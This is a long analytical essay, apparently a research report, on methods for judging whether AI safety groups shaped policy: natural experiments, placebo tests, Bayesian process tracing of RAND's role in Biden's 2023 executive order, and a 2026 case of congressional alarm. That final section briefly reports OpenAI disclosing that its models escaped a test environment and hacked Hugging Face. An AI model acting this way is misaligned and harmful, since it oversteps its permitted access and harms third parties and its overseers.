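Elections replace many officials at once, usually for reasons that have little to do with AI. Labour kept the AI Safety Institute after winning the July 2024 election, so Rishi Sunak's own worries can't be the only thing that sustained Britain's policy. Leicht (2024) judged in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy*, five months after the election, that Labour was mostly upholding the Conservatives' commitments on safety.

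Several other explanations fit that record. Labour's ministers had also lived through ChatGPT's release. Civil servants stayed in their posts, and some had come from safety groups or had worked with them for a year. The main flaw is that we can observe only one British government. Comparing what else Labour inherited partly addresses this. In August 2024 Labour shelved £1.3 billion of its predecessor's plans for computing, including a supercomputer in Edinburgh, but kept the AI Safety Institute, so it did not preserve every AI project out of inertia. However, the institute was also far cheaper, which may fully explain why Labour kept it.

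The change of US president in January 2025 was a harsher test because Donald Trump opposed Joe Biden's approach. Trump revoked Biden's executive order, ending the requirement that developers of the largest models report their safety tests. The government's testing institute continued under another name. Leicht, who works at an AI policy think tank, warned before the inauguration that the order was in danger and blamed advocates for failing to protect it from partisan politics. He also argued that institutes meet less resistance than binding rules.

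If Leicht is right about that, the survival of both countries' institutes is better evidence that the kind of policy mattered than that anyone's ties did. He also doubted that the advocates' work since 2022 had done much to raise the chance of comprehensive safety legislation by 2028. This is a counterfactual claim from someone who favours such legislation, but it rests on his judgement, not on a comparison.

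The main flaw of the American test is that the election changed the president, his party's priorities, his donors and his advisers at once. Comparing agencies might help, because political appointees left in January 2025 while many career staff stayed. If ties to safety groups sustained work on AI risk, agencies whose ties ran through appointees should have cut that work more than agencies whose ties ran through career staff. Nobody appears to have tried this, and the administration's uneven staff cuts in 2025 would complicate the comparison.

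### The collapse of FTX

The cryptocurrency exchange FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022, 19 days before ChatGPT was released. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had financed the Future Fund, which had promised money to many organisations working on AI risk. FTX failed because of how it had used its customers' money. AI policy therefore did not cause the loss of funding, which makes the collapse the most attractive natural experiment on the list.

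The FTX Future Fund collapsed in November 2022, so a researcher could sort the groups that existed that October by how much of their budget came from the fund, and then follow the officials linked to each group. If the groups influenced policy, officials whose advisers lost their funding should have done less about AI risk in 2023 than officials whose advisers kept it. ChatGPT affected all of these officials, but a difference-in-differences comparison would remove its effect if it affected both sets of officials equally.

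FTX's failure is a useful test only if the groups that lost money did less as a result. If another funder replaced the money within weeks, there would be no effect to measure. The Future Fund was also less than a year old and may have favoured newer and riskier projects, which would have had few contacts in government. Several of the groups that briefed Congress in 2023 did not yet exist when FTX failed.

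The main flaw is that the scandal also affected groups the fund had not supported. Bankman-Fried was effective altruism's best-known donor and had also given heavily to politicians, so officials may have become warier of everyone in the movement, including groups that never took his money. If so, the comparison group would have lost influence too, and the gap between the two groups would understate the grants' effect. No published study seems to have used the collapse to test influence on AI policy.

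### Placebo tests

Each of these comparisons needs a check like Montgomery and Nyhan's. The simplest is whether offices tied to the safety groups also moved on issues those groups never worked on. Suppose offices with fellows increased their mentions of AI by three more than other offices did, and their mentions of rural broadband by two more. Most of the apparent effect on AI then seems to reflect a general interest in technology policy. Subtracting the broadband gap from the AI gap leaves one mention that the fellows might have caused.

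Farm subsidies would be a weak placebo issue because they are so far from AI that finding no gap there would provide little reassurance. Cryptocurrency is close enough to AI that the same fellow might have worked on it. Even broadband is imperfect. On Hall and Deardorff's account of lobbying as help for allies, a free fellow gives the office's other staff more time for other issues. The office's work on broadband could therefore rise because of the fellow, and subtracting that rise would hide part of a real effect.

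Future ties make a better placebo where enough of them exist. Offices that will take their first fellow next year should not already be pulling ahead this year. If they are, their interest in AI was growing before any fellow arrived. A researcher can also repeat the analysis as if the fellows had arrived in 2020. An apparent effect that year would mean the method picks up something other than the fellows' influence.

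These tests are most convincing when they could have failed. With 15 fellows, almost any placebo estimate will be too imprecise to distinguish from zero. Counting that as a pass would repeat the weakness in Montgomery and Nyhan's test of future aides.

The table shows what each explanation predicts if it is the only one at work. "Proposal" marks a test that nobody seems to have run on AI policy.

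| Test | Status | Influence | Common shock | Selective recruitment | Reverse influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fellow's term ends | Proposal | AI work falls, unless the fellow changed minds | Office moves like the others | Office stays interested and finds other help | Office unchanged; the group drifts from the office's views |
| Two offices want one fellow | Proposal | The host does more than the runner-up | Both move alike | Both move alike | Both move alike; the group adopts the host's priorities |
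| Legislators leave an AI committee | Proposal | Tied ones keep up more AI work | Tied and untied ones drop it alike | Tied ones keep up more AI work | The group takes up the new committee's concerns |
| Applicants just miss a fellowship | Proposal for effects on policy | Offices that get a fellow do more | Offices move alike | Offices act alike, whoever they hire | Fellows' views move towards the government's; near misses' do not |
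| Britain changes government, 2024 | Happened; no formal study | Policy lasts where ties last | Policy lasts, because Labour saw ChatGPT too | Policy lapses unless Labour shares the worry | Groups adopt Labour's language |
| The US changes government, 2025 | Happened; no formal study | Work shrinks most where tied officials left | Work continues while the technology advances | Policy follows the new president's views | Groups adopt Trump's language |
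| FTX collapses, 2022 | Happened; no formal study | Officials linked to defunded groups do less | Officials move alike after ChatGPT | Officials keep their views and find other advisers | Policy unchanged; groups change only if officials do |
| Placebo: an unrelated technology issue | Proposal | Little or no gap | No gap | A gap, if tied offices favour technology policy generally | No gap |
| Placebo: offices that will have ties next year | Proposal | No early rise | They move like the others | They pull ahead early | No early rise; the group changes after contact |

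## What can documents and interviews show about a single decision?

Comparisons across offices need many similar decisions, but some of the most important AI policies came from a single decision. Critics of AI safety groups often cite President Biden's executive order of October 2023, because RAND helped with it while taking grants from Open Philanthropy. Researchers can't compare that order with the same order written without RAND, because no such order exists. For cases like this, they use process tracing. They work out what each explanation implies about who proposed what and when, then check dated documents and testimony to see which explanation fits.

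### Four tests

The political scientist Stephen Van Evera divided this kind of evidence into four tests in 1997.

- A straw in the wind makes an explanation only slightly more or less likely. For example, an official might have met a safety group a week before finishing a draft. Officials meet many groups, so the meeting may have had nothing to do with the draft.
- A hoop test is one that an explanation must pass to survive. A group can't have influenced a clause unless it proposed the idea before officials settled on it. Ian Hogarth's essay fails this test as an explanation for Britain's AI taskforce, which ministers had announced a month earlier.
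- A smoking gun strongly supports an explanation, but failing to find one proves little. An example would be an email in which an official tells a colleague that a clause came from a group's memo. Officials might say this only by phone, or not at all.
- A doubly decisive test supports one explanation and rules out the others. Suppose a complete set of drafts and notes shows that officials had chosen to license AI companies, then received a memo proposing a reporting rule instead, and switched the next day for the reasons in the memo. Records this complete are rare.

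The table shows how much each test could change the estimate of someone who starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that a group was the main cause of a clause. The chances of finding the evidence are invented.

| Test | Chance of finding the evidence if the group was the main cause | Chance if it was not | Belief if the evidence turns up | Belief if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | 0.6 | 0.4 | 60% | 40% |
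| Hoop | 0.98 | 0.5 | 66% | 4% |
| Smoking gun | 0.2 | 0.01 | 95% | 45% |
| Doubly decisive | 0.95 | 0.02 | 98% | 5% |

### When a memo comes before the official draft

The same arithmetic, known as Bayes' rule, works with more than two explanations. In another invented example, a researcher first thinks four explanations are equally likely to be the main reason a new AI rule contains a certain clause. The researcher then finds a safety group's memo that contains the clause and is dated earlier than any official draft that includes it. To update the probability of each explanation, the researcher multiplies its starting probability by the chance of finding such a memo if that explanation were true, then divides the result by the sum of all four products.

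| Main cause | Before | Chance of finding the memo | Product | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influence | 25% | 0.6 | 0.15 | 57% |
| Selective recruitment | 25% | 0.3 | 0.075 | 29% |
| Common shock | 25% | 0.1 | 0.025 | 10% |
| Reverse influence | 25% | 0.05 | 0.0125 | 5% |

The memo is evidence against reverse influence, since a group that copies the government would usually write after it. It is weaker evidence against selective recruitment, because a like-minded adviser may have been the first to write down what the official already intended.

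A record of what the official wanted before meeting the group would best distinguish influence from recruitment. Suppose the chance that the official's old notes already contain the clause is 5% under influence, 50% under recruitment, 20% under a common shock and 30% under reverse influence. If the clause is there, the probability of recruitment rises to 70% and that of influence falls to 14%. If the notes are complete and the clause is missing, the probability of influence rises to 68% and that of recruitment falls to 18%.

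These results depend on the starting probabilities. Someone who began with influence at 10% and the other explanations at 30% each would put influence at 31% after finding the memo. The results also depend on how the researcher searched. Anyone who reads the memos of fifty groups will probably find one that anticipates a given clause, so a match found that way is much weaker evidence. Two newspaper stories based on the same leak count as one piece of evidence.

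### RAND and the 2023 executive order

The dispute over RAND is mainly about Section 4 of the Biden administration's *Executive Order 14110* (2023). That section used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, to make companies tell the government about their most powerful models. Companies had to report their training plans, their safety test results, and how they protected a model's weights, the numbers someone would need to steal to copy it. Until the Commerce Department set its own threshold, the rule covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ if the training data was mainly biological.

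RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, had publicly proposed much of this rule months earlier. In *Challenges to U.S. National Security and Competitiveness Posed by AI* (2023), his Senate testimony of 8 March, he suggested only that the government consider tracking powerful computing hardware and its uses. On 19 April, in *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), he recommended using the Defense Production Act to make companies report large computing clusters, training runs and models. He gave 10²⁷ "bit operations" as an example threshold for training runs. By 22 June, in *Advancing Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), his example was 10²⁶ operations, the figure that appeared in the order four months later. The claim that RAND influenced the rule therefore passes the hoop test.

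RAND also worked on the order in private. In a letter to Matheny, Senator Ted Cruz (2024), then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote that Matheny had acknowledged that RAND helped the White House draft the order, but that a RAND spokesperson later described the help as initial recommendations for some provisions. Politico reported that Jeff Alstott and others at RAND had supplied "substantial" written drafts and were especially involved in Section 4. It seems safe to conclude that RAND contributed something, since its own accounts agree on that. None of these accounts shows which sentences came from RAND or what the White House would have written without its help.

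The $16 million that Cruz cited matches two grants from Open Philanthropy, both for Matheny to spend at his discretion. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research* (2023) records the first, $5.5 million in April 2023, and praises Matheny's earlier work, including in the White House. Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* (2023) records the second, $10.5 million in October. Matheny had already suggested tracking hardware in March, before the first grant, and the second came too late to pay for much of the drafting. The April grant may have let RAND put more people on the subject, but the grants are only weak evidence that the funding influenced the decision.

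Cruz also claimed that the order "captures all six" recommendations in Alstott's testimony of 19 September. The table compares *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies* (Alstott, 2023) with Section 4 of the order.

| Alstott's recommendation | What Section 4 did |
|---|---|
| Make owners report large computing clusters, secure them and check who is training powerful models on them | Required reports on clusters; planned a rule for cloud companies to report foreign customers who train large models |
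| Require developers of models above 10²⁶ operations to guard against theft | Required developers to report their security measures, but set no minimum |
| Have independent assessors check these models, and hold back unsafe ones | Required developers to report test results, with no power to block a release |
| Create a safe harbour in which companies can share safety problems | No equivalent |
| Require gene synthesis companies to check their customers | Encouraged companies to screen customers |
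| Require screening of synthetic genetic material above a set length | Encouraged screening, and planned to make federally funded researchers buy from companies that do it |

Section 4 covers five of the six subjects but adopts none of the recommendations in full. The White House may have weakened RAND's advice, partly because a president cannot create a licensing system without authority from Congress. Alstott's testimony is also a poor baseline because he gave it only six weeks before Biden signed the order. If RAND was already helping with the order by then, some of his recommendations might reflect what he knew the White House was planning. Matheny's April testimony is better evidence because it came earlier.

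### Other sources for the same ideas

Ben Buchanan already believed that computing power mattered when he became Biden's special adviser on AI in June 2023. In ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, he dates that belief to 2018–2020, and he argued for it in *Foreign Affairs* in 2020. According to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026), government records show that Matheny had hired Buchanan from CSET into the White House. This looks like selective recruitment, since the two men had worked together and probably agreed on many things by 2023.

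But someone can think computing power is important without wanting companies to report their training runs, and RAND might have persuaded Buchanan to support reporting. Open Philanthropy's grants to CSET may also have helped him develop his views or find an audience for them, though he gives more credit to GPT-3 and to a 2020 paper on how AI improves with more computing power.

Companies had already promised to do some of what the order required. *Biden signing new AI order* (Boak and O'Brien, 2023) reported that the order built on voluntary commitments the White House had secured earlier that year. By June 2024, 15 companies had made such commitments, according to Buchanan in the Washington AI Network's *Exclusive interview* (2024). The first seven had promised in July 2023 to test models before release, protect their weights and develop ways to label AI-generated content. The order has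 provisions on all three. But the commitments did not include a legal duty to report training runs above a numerical threshold.

The section on foreign cloud customers has an even older source. It extended an order of 19 January 2021, in which President Trump told the Commerce Department to propose rules for checking those customers' identities. RAND recommended broader checks in 2023, but the government already had the basic idea.

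Other groups besides RAND also recommended regulating AI by computing power. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* notes that various scholars and AI companies have supported a threshold. CNAS (2023) advised the White House in July 2023 to track data centres that could train the most advanced models and to check the identity of their biggest users. Open Philanthropy funded CNAS as well as RAND, so CNAS's advice weakens the case for RAND's influence more than the case for the influence of the whole network.

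Biden's own experiences may also have made him more worried about AI. Bruce Reed, his deputy chief of staff, told Boak and O'Brien that Biden had seen fake images of himself and heard about voice cloning. At Camp David, Biden also watched a *Mission: Impossible* film in which a rogue AI sinks a submarine. If Biden hadn't already been concerned, Reed said, "he saw plenty more to worry about". The film opened in July 2023, so it may have given Biden another reason to hurry, but it can't explain RAND's proposals or why the White House began work on AI that spring.

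RAND most plausibly influenced the form of the reporting rule. Biden would very probably have issued some order on AI without RAND, since he had told his staff to move quickly and had been discussing the subject for months with scientists, companies and civil rights groups. The choice of the Defense Production Act is harder to explain without RAND, but government lawyers knew that law well and could have thought of it themselves.

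### Would the order have looked like the Blueprint?

The White House published its Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights in October 2022, eight weeks before ChatGPT's release. It set out principles for automated systems, such as protection from discrimination and access to a human alternative, but had no legal force. One way to argue that the safety groups had influence is to use the Blueprint as Y₀, what the 2023 order would have looked like without them, and credit them with whatever the order added.

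The argument has some support. The same administration issued both documents, and the order cites the Blueprint as a foundation for its work on civil rights. The order's focus on hiring, housing and health care continues the Blueprint's approach, but its reporting rule for powerful models clearly departs from it.

But ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out between the two documents. Even if no safety group had existed, the White House would probably have paid more attention to general-purpose models in 2023 than in 2022. Attributing the whole difference to the groups therefore credits them with the effect of these releases.

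The Blueprint was also only one part of the administration's AI policy. The Commerce Department restricted chip sales to China three days after the Blueprint was published, so officials were already treating AI as a national security issue. In CSIS's *International AI Policy* (2024), Buchanan defended the administration's AI policies as consistent and the work of "the same people". But he had a reason to play down any change of direction, and he credited the Blueprint to Alondra Nelson and her team in the White House science office. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who had helped write it, had left the government by the time Biden signed the order. Some of the difference between the Blueprint and the order could have come from a change of staff.

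A better guess at Y₀ would combine the Blueprint with Trump's 2021 order on cloud customers, the companies' voluntary commitments and the government's existing guidance on gene synthesis. Most of Section 4 then has a plausible source other than RAND's advice, with the compulsory reporting rule as the main exception. Safety groups could also have affected the voluntary commitments, so this baseline may still include some of their influence.

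### Shared wording and public comments

Like a plagiarism checker, text-reuse software searches for strings of words that appear in two documents. It works best on unusual wording. Phrases such as "safe, secure, and trustworthy" were so common in AI policy by 2023 that finding one in two documents is weak evidence of who borrowed from whom.

The shared threshold of 10²⁶ looks more distinctive, but anyone who wanted a round power of ten just above existing models might have picked it. Alstott described it as several times larger than any system yet made. Matheny's earlier figure of 10²⁷ bit operations could also have been close to it, since that is about 6 × 10²⁵ operations if each operation handles 16 bits.

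The order's more unusual details would be better evidence. Its threshold of 10²³ for biological models and its definition of a large cluster, which depends on network speed, do not appear in RAND's public testimony from 2023. An outside memo that included both details before any White House document did would be nearly conclusive evidence of outside influence.

Others also copy wording from government. California's 2024 AI safety bill used the same 10²⁶ threshold, according to ABC News' *How do you know when AI is powerful enough to be dangerous?*. A researcher who found the number in a think tank's paper from that year would have to consider whether the think tank had copied it from Biden.

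Public comments are useful because they come with dates and names. US agencies must usually invite comments on a proposed rule and consider them before issuing the final version. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, studied 2,664 comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. In comments of equal length, civil society organisations cited 2.3 times as many sources as businesses did, and universities 2.4 times as many. About 42% of citations to research were to preprints, which had not yet been peer reviewed.

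Many commenters cited their own organisation's work, but 38 of the 779 accounted for 55% of these self-citations. Such citations could help with process tracing, because if an agency relies on an obscure paper that only one commenter mentioned, that comment is a likely source.

Tran and colleagues measured what evidence commenters supplied, not whether it changed anything. They included only cases where the government later issued a response, and excluded very short attachments and mass campaigns. They also describe a study by Love of 854 federal rules, in which about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies may cite a comment to show a court that they considered it, so a citation is weak evidence of influence.

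A match between a comment and a policy is even weaker evidence of influence. The Institute for Security and Technology's *IST Statement on President Trump’s AI Action Plan and Related Executive Orders* (2025) welcomed that many of the issues it had raised in February were "reflected" in Trump's orders that July. The White House had received more than 10,000 comments on the plan, so plenty of other groups could make the same claim.

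### Who gains from claiming or denying influence?

Advocates and funders gain from claiming credit because donors want results, critics from alleging capture, and officials from appearing to have made up their own minds. Cruz was trying to discredit the order, which he portrayed as part of a plan to censor Americans. Buchanan told the Washington Examiner that he "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff". Like most of those who replied to Politico, he was denying outside control, which leaves open whether he took ideas from RAND.

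Officials can claim credit as well as deny influence. In Good Morning America's *Obama helped President Biden draft AI executive order*, an aide to Barack Obama described how the former president had consulted company leaders, advocates and academics to inform the administration's approach. A White House official said Biden had been involved throughout. Both accounts could be true, but neither speaker had much reason to mention RAND.

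The same organisation may also describe its role differently as its interests change. RAND had reason to be proud of its help when the order was new, and to play it down once Politico started asking questions. Statements that go against the speaker's interest deserve more weight. The Washington Examiner's article, for instance, criticises Open Philanthropy's network but acknowledges that donors often support people who already agree with them.

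Interviewers can reduce these biases by asking about events before asking who deserves credit. Answers to "When did you first see the 10²⁶ threshold, and in which document?" are easier to check than answers to "How important was RAND?" Interviewers should also speak to the drafters separately and ask them which proposals they rejected, since people who want to exaggerate a group's influence tend to remember only its successes.

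### Finding the missing records

The most useful records would be successive drafts of the order, with dates and names. Emails could show how a proposal reached the drafters, and calendars could show whom they met and when, but not what anyone said. Cruz asked RAND for a detailed account of its role. According to the Benton Institute's summary, *Sen Cruz Sounds Alarm Over Industry Role* (2024), he also asked for a list of meetings. He was in the Senate minority and could not compel an answer on his own, though a committee majority can issue a subpoena.

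RAND is a private organisation, so the US Freedom of Information Act does not cover its files. The act does cover the Commerce Department and the White House science office, which may have kept RAND's messages to them, but not the president's closest advisers or the National Security Council. Agencies can usually withhold drafts that would reveal their internal deliberations, and they sometimes treat advice from outside consultants the same way. These rules limit what researchers can learn. The documents that the Washington Examiner obtained, for example, show who hired Buchanan and who paid him, but not where the reporting rule came from.

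Biden's White House records will open to requests in January 2030, five years after he left office, but some confidential advice could stay closed until 2037. Until then, the best place to look is the files of the Commerce Department, which had to carry out the reporting rule and probably commented on drafts. The key document is the earliest official outline that includes the rule. If officials wrote it before Matheny's testimony of 19 April 2023, that testimony can't have been their source, and researchers would need to look for earlier private advice from RAND. If the outline came later and cited his proposal, RAND would have a strong claim to credit for the rule.

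## What caused Washington's alarm about AI in 2026?

The public can't request Biden's White House records until 2030, but a more recent case already has plenty of evidence with clear dates. In September 2026, dozens of members of Congress suddenly demanded action on the risk that AI could kill everyone. Some people credit advocates, who had spent years briefing lawmakers and warning the public. The Stanford Review, a conservative student newspaper, accuses effective altruist groups of coordinating the alarm, and Trump administration officials have made similar attacks. A third explanation, which doesn't require a campaign, is that AI systems did something frightening, people who build them said they were frightened too, and politicians and voters reacted.

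### From the disclosure to the accord

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its models had left a test environment and broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Two days later Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. POLITICO's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) reports that the bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to slow or shut down models it considered too dangerous, and would require companies to report incidents and build the means to turn their models off.

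On 28 July more than 1,200 employees of AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter about the prospect of AI automating AI research. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the letter. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who reprinted and endorsed it in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, stressed that the signers wanted the US government to help prepare ways to slow development but were not yet asking for a slowdown.

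Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic on 8 September, after three years training models there and at OpenAI. He wrote that the people building AI believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". His first post had 169 million views within a week, according to *The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity* (Osterhout, 2026). *US lawmakers call for new AI rules* (Geo News, 2026) reported that Evan Hubinger, who still worked at Anthropic, agreed with him and put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years above 10%. By 11 September dozens of members of Congress, mostly Democrats, had called for urgent action, according to *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026).

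President Trump called the idea of an AI takeover a hoax on 14 September. On 29 September, he ordered agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence", and AI companies joined him in signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments.

### Was the Kill Switch Act ready before the incident?

Two days is very little time to write a bill with revenue thresholds, graduated emergency powers and two levels of fines, or to line up supporters for it. The AI Policy Network, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), ControlAI and the Alliance for Secure AI all backed the bill at its launch (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident*, 2026). ARI wrote its endorsement before Lieu and Moran introduced the bill (MacKenzie, *ARI Applauds Bipartisan AI Kill Switch Act*).

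Parts of the bill also have earlier origins. In June, Moran had introduced a separate bill on reporting AI incidents. Lieu argued for the bill's new powers partly by pointing to the Commerce Department's use of export controls to restrict access to two Anthropic models with advanced hacking abilities. In an article defending the bill, he complained that Washington "had to improvise with a blunt trade instrument."

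So Lieu's staff had probably started drafting before 21 July. They could have worked very fast and borrowed from Moran's earlier bill, but they more likely had a draft already. If so, the incident can't have caused the bill, though it may have determined when Lieu introduced it and perhaps added a clause or two. It also gave him a better argument. On 6 August he said that further hacks by AI agents were making the bill more urgent (Rep. Ted Lieu's office, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026).

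An early draft of the Kill Switch Act would have given safety groups more time to influence the bill. Their endorsements suggest they knew what was in it, but not that they proposed any of it. ControlAI campaigns for a global ban on superintelligence, which the bill would not impose. Dated drafts and the emails between Lieu's staff and the four groups would be much stronger evidence of whether the groups influenced it. The Freedom of Information Act doesn't cover Congress, so Lieu, Moran or one of the groups would have to release them.

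### Which lawmakers responded first?

Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat* (2026) describes dozens of lawmakers promoting new proposals after years of limited action. But several of the most prominent proposals were older than the alarm. Roll Call's *AI rush prompts raft of guardrail proposals* (2025) had already noted Senator Josh Hawley's visible role in AI regulation in October 2025. He and Senator Richard Blumenthal had introduced a bill that year to create a federal programme for assessing AI systems. Solender's *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026) reports that they cited "rogue AI agent swarms" in a September 2026 letter asking for a vote on the bill.

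Senator Mark Warner had also acted before the shock of OpenAI's disclosure, proposing that companies submit their most powerful models to the National Security Agency for testing, according to Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026).

The table compares what some of these lawmakers did before and after 21 July. "Earlier views" means that a lawmaker's existing interest in AI is enough to explain the response, as selective recruitment would predict.

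| Lawmakers | Before 21 July | Afterwards | Best explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lieu | Wanted evidence of a specific harm in 2024 | Introduced the Kill Switch Act | Shock, though advocates had two years to persuade him |
| Moran | Bill on reporting AI incidents | Co-sponsored the Act; urged caution in September | Earlier views |
| Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan | Published their own plan for advanced AI | Obernolte introduced an amended version on 23 July | Earlier views |
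| Warner | Proposed compulsory testing | Said the incident showed why testing was needed | Earlier views |
| Hawley and Blumenthal | Bill on assessing AI | Pressed for a vote | Earlier views, with the shock prompting the letter |
| John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar | Start of work on their bill unknown | Thune discussed it in late July | Unclear, but not Coxon's warning |
| Bernie Sanders | Made a video with a safety researcher | Announced a bill to ban superintelligence | Influence or selective recruitment |

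Lieu's case is the best evidence that events mattered. In October 2023 he was noncommittal when a safety advocate pressed him to restrict open-source AI. The next year he was still unconvinced that Congress had to crack down on advanced models, saying in POLITICO's *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand*, "I would need to know what is the threat or the harm." When he introduced the Kill Switch Act two years later, he thought events had met that condition and said the danger was "no longer theoretical". But if his staff were already drafting in early July, something before the OpenAI incident had started to change his mind, such as the hacking abilities of Anthropic's models or a safety group's briefing.

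A dramatic event can easily get credit for work already under way, as happened with the Senate bill from Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar. Coxon's resignation may well have sped up the bill, but it came about six weeks too late to have started it. Thune, the Senate majority leader, had told Reuters about the bill in late July, as Reuters' Courtney Rozen noted. Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, also described it on 10 September as already in the works. LaCasse (2026) nevertheless wrote that the resignation had largely motivated the bill.

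Cruz's case also helps test whether lawmakers needed friendly ties with safety groups to respond. In 2024 he had attacked RAND for taking Open Philanthropy's money while helping with Biden's executive order. He was now working on a bill about catastrophic risks, which he described as biological and nuclear threats. The network he had criticised seems an unlikely source of his concern, though he may have wanted a modest federal law to head off a stricter one.

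### Why did most of Congress wait until September?

POLITICO's and Reuters' stories of 23 July mention only about ten lawmakers with proposals, compared with the dozens who spoke up in September. If events alone drove the alarm, it is odd that a resignation moved more members of Congress than a break-in at a company by AI models did. The summer recess doesn't fully explain the delay, because the House was also in recess when Coxon resigned and members still responded, often on X.

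One difference is that Coxon's warning was much easier to understand. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) compares it to Boeing's head of safety telling passengers before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe. Researchers had discussed such probabilities for years, but most people outside the companies took them as a safety alarm. More hacks had also followed the July incident, and the midterm elections were only eight weeks away.

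Coxon's resignation was an event for Congress, but it was also an attempt to persuade people, which blurs the distinction between an event and a campaign. He expressed a fear that AI safety researchers had written about for more than a decade. Paul Christiano, who once advised Open Philanthropy, also warned that week about losing control of superintelligence. Without the safety movement, Coxon might have had different worries, and fewer well-known researchers would have been ready to back him. That would be influence through ideas, which a study of ties to Congress would miss.

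The warning also did not convince everyone who heard it. A senior Democrat on a congressional committee told Solender anonymously, "I think he's wrong," and said that extreme predictions usually damage a person's credibility. The Daily Wire's *Only a Few People Win From AI Hysteria* criticized news coverage for omitting how briefly Coxon had worked at Anthropic (four months, according to Solender). His short time there may be relevant to whether people should have believed him, but it has little to do with whether he caused the alarm.

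### The evidence for coordination

In mid-September the Defense Department posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X. David Sacks, by then Trump's former AI chief, called the organisations linked to effective altruism and their push for tougher rules the "Doomer Industrial Complex". *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) reports both attacks, but neither is evidence of coordination.

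Wang (2026) tries to supply that evidence in *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, a Stanford Review investigation. Wang alleges a "premeditated effort" by effective altruists to win public support for a government-mandated slowdown, using the OpenAI incident, the open letter and Coxon's resignation. Much of the argument concerns Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, two non-profits that gave *Pacing the Frontier* organisational support.

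Wang traces the careers and donations of Guidelight's leaders. Page Hedley spoke at an effective altruism conference in 2016 and was a director from 2024 to 2025 at Longview Philanthropy, which had received $17.9 million from the FTX Future Fund. Steven Adler had worked at the Roots of Progress Institute, and in April he donated to a political action committee that gets most of its money from a group Anthropic funds. Encode's supporters include the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

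These facts suggest that the organisers belonged to a community with shared funders and beliefs, but they are little evidence of a plan. The Future Fund collapsed in November 2022, more than a year before Hedley joined Longview, so its grant is only a very indirect link to a letter published in 2026. The Roots of Progress Institute promotes technological progress, so a job there is poor evidence of a wish to slow AI down. Adler's donation shows that he and Anthropic supported the same political committee, but people with similar views often do that without consulting each other.

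The bigger problem is that effective altruists fund so much of AI safety that almost anyone organising a letter about it would have such ties. Suppose a search like Wang's would find these ties 95% of the time if the groups had coordinated the alarm, and 80% of the time if they had not. Finding them should then raise a 50% estimate of the chance of coordination to only 54%. Messages sent before 8 September would be far stronger evidence if they showed that safety groups knew about Coxon's resignation and had prepared lawmakers to respond.

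Wang also points out that Anthropic ranks second among contributors to Lieu's campaign committee for 2025–26 and first among Obernolte's. Federal law bars companies from giving directly to candidates, so these rankings presumably combine gifts from employees and a political action committee. Neither member had long supported strict rules. In 2024 Lieu was unconvinced and Obernolte called licensing "the wrong path". The donors may have been supporting the members' newer positions, or seeking access to two important members. Lieu and Obernolte had led the House's AI task force, which consulted more than 100 experts from industry, academia, government and civil society, according to Lieu's office.

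A researcher would need the date of each gift and of each bill's first draft to see whether the donations followed the lawmakers' positions. Even a gift that came first would not show that effective altruist groups coordinated the bills, because Anthropic is a company with its own interests. Critics disagree about whom to blame. *Claude’s cultish creators see AI doom* (Wilcox, 2026) blames a "years-long campaign" by Anthropic to shape the industry's rules in its favour. *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI* (Wimbish and Dayen, 2026) suggests that Anthropic and OpenAI might want a slowdown because they are spending so much money. That motive might help explain what their executives said, but it fits Coxon poorly, since he gave up his equity when he resigned.

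Wang's best evidence is that Guidelight and Encode helped with the letter, which was one of the events that preceded the September alarm. The organisers' backgrounds help explain why they wanted to take part. But Wang describes the letter as a call to slow AI development, while the signatories asked only for the tools to do so. The letter also doesn't mention the OpenAI incident. More than 1,200 signatures is a lot to collect within a week of the disclosure, so the organisers had probably started earlier. If so, they didn't plan the letter as a response to the incident, which they couldn't have foreseen, though they could have published it sooner because of it.

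The list of signers suggests a shared community more than a single chain of command. Mowshowitz reproduces a count in which 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed, compared with 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google's. Anthropic has deeper roots in effective altruism, but its chief executive also signed, which may have encouraged the staff. Dean Ball, who had helped write Trump's AI Action Plan and now worked at OpenAI, signed too. He said he did not know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary but wanted a plan for one.

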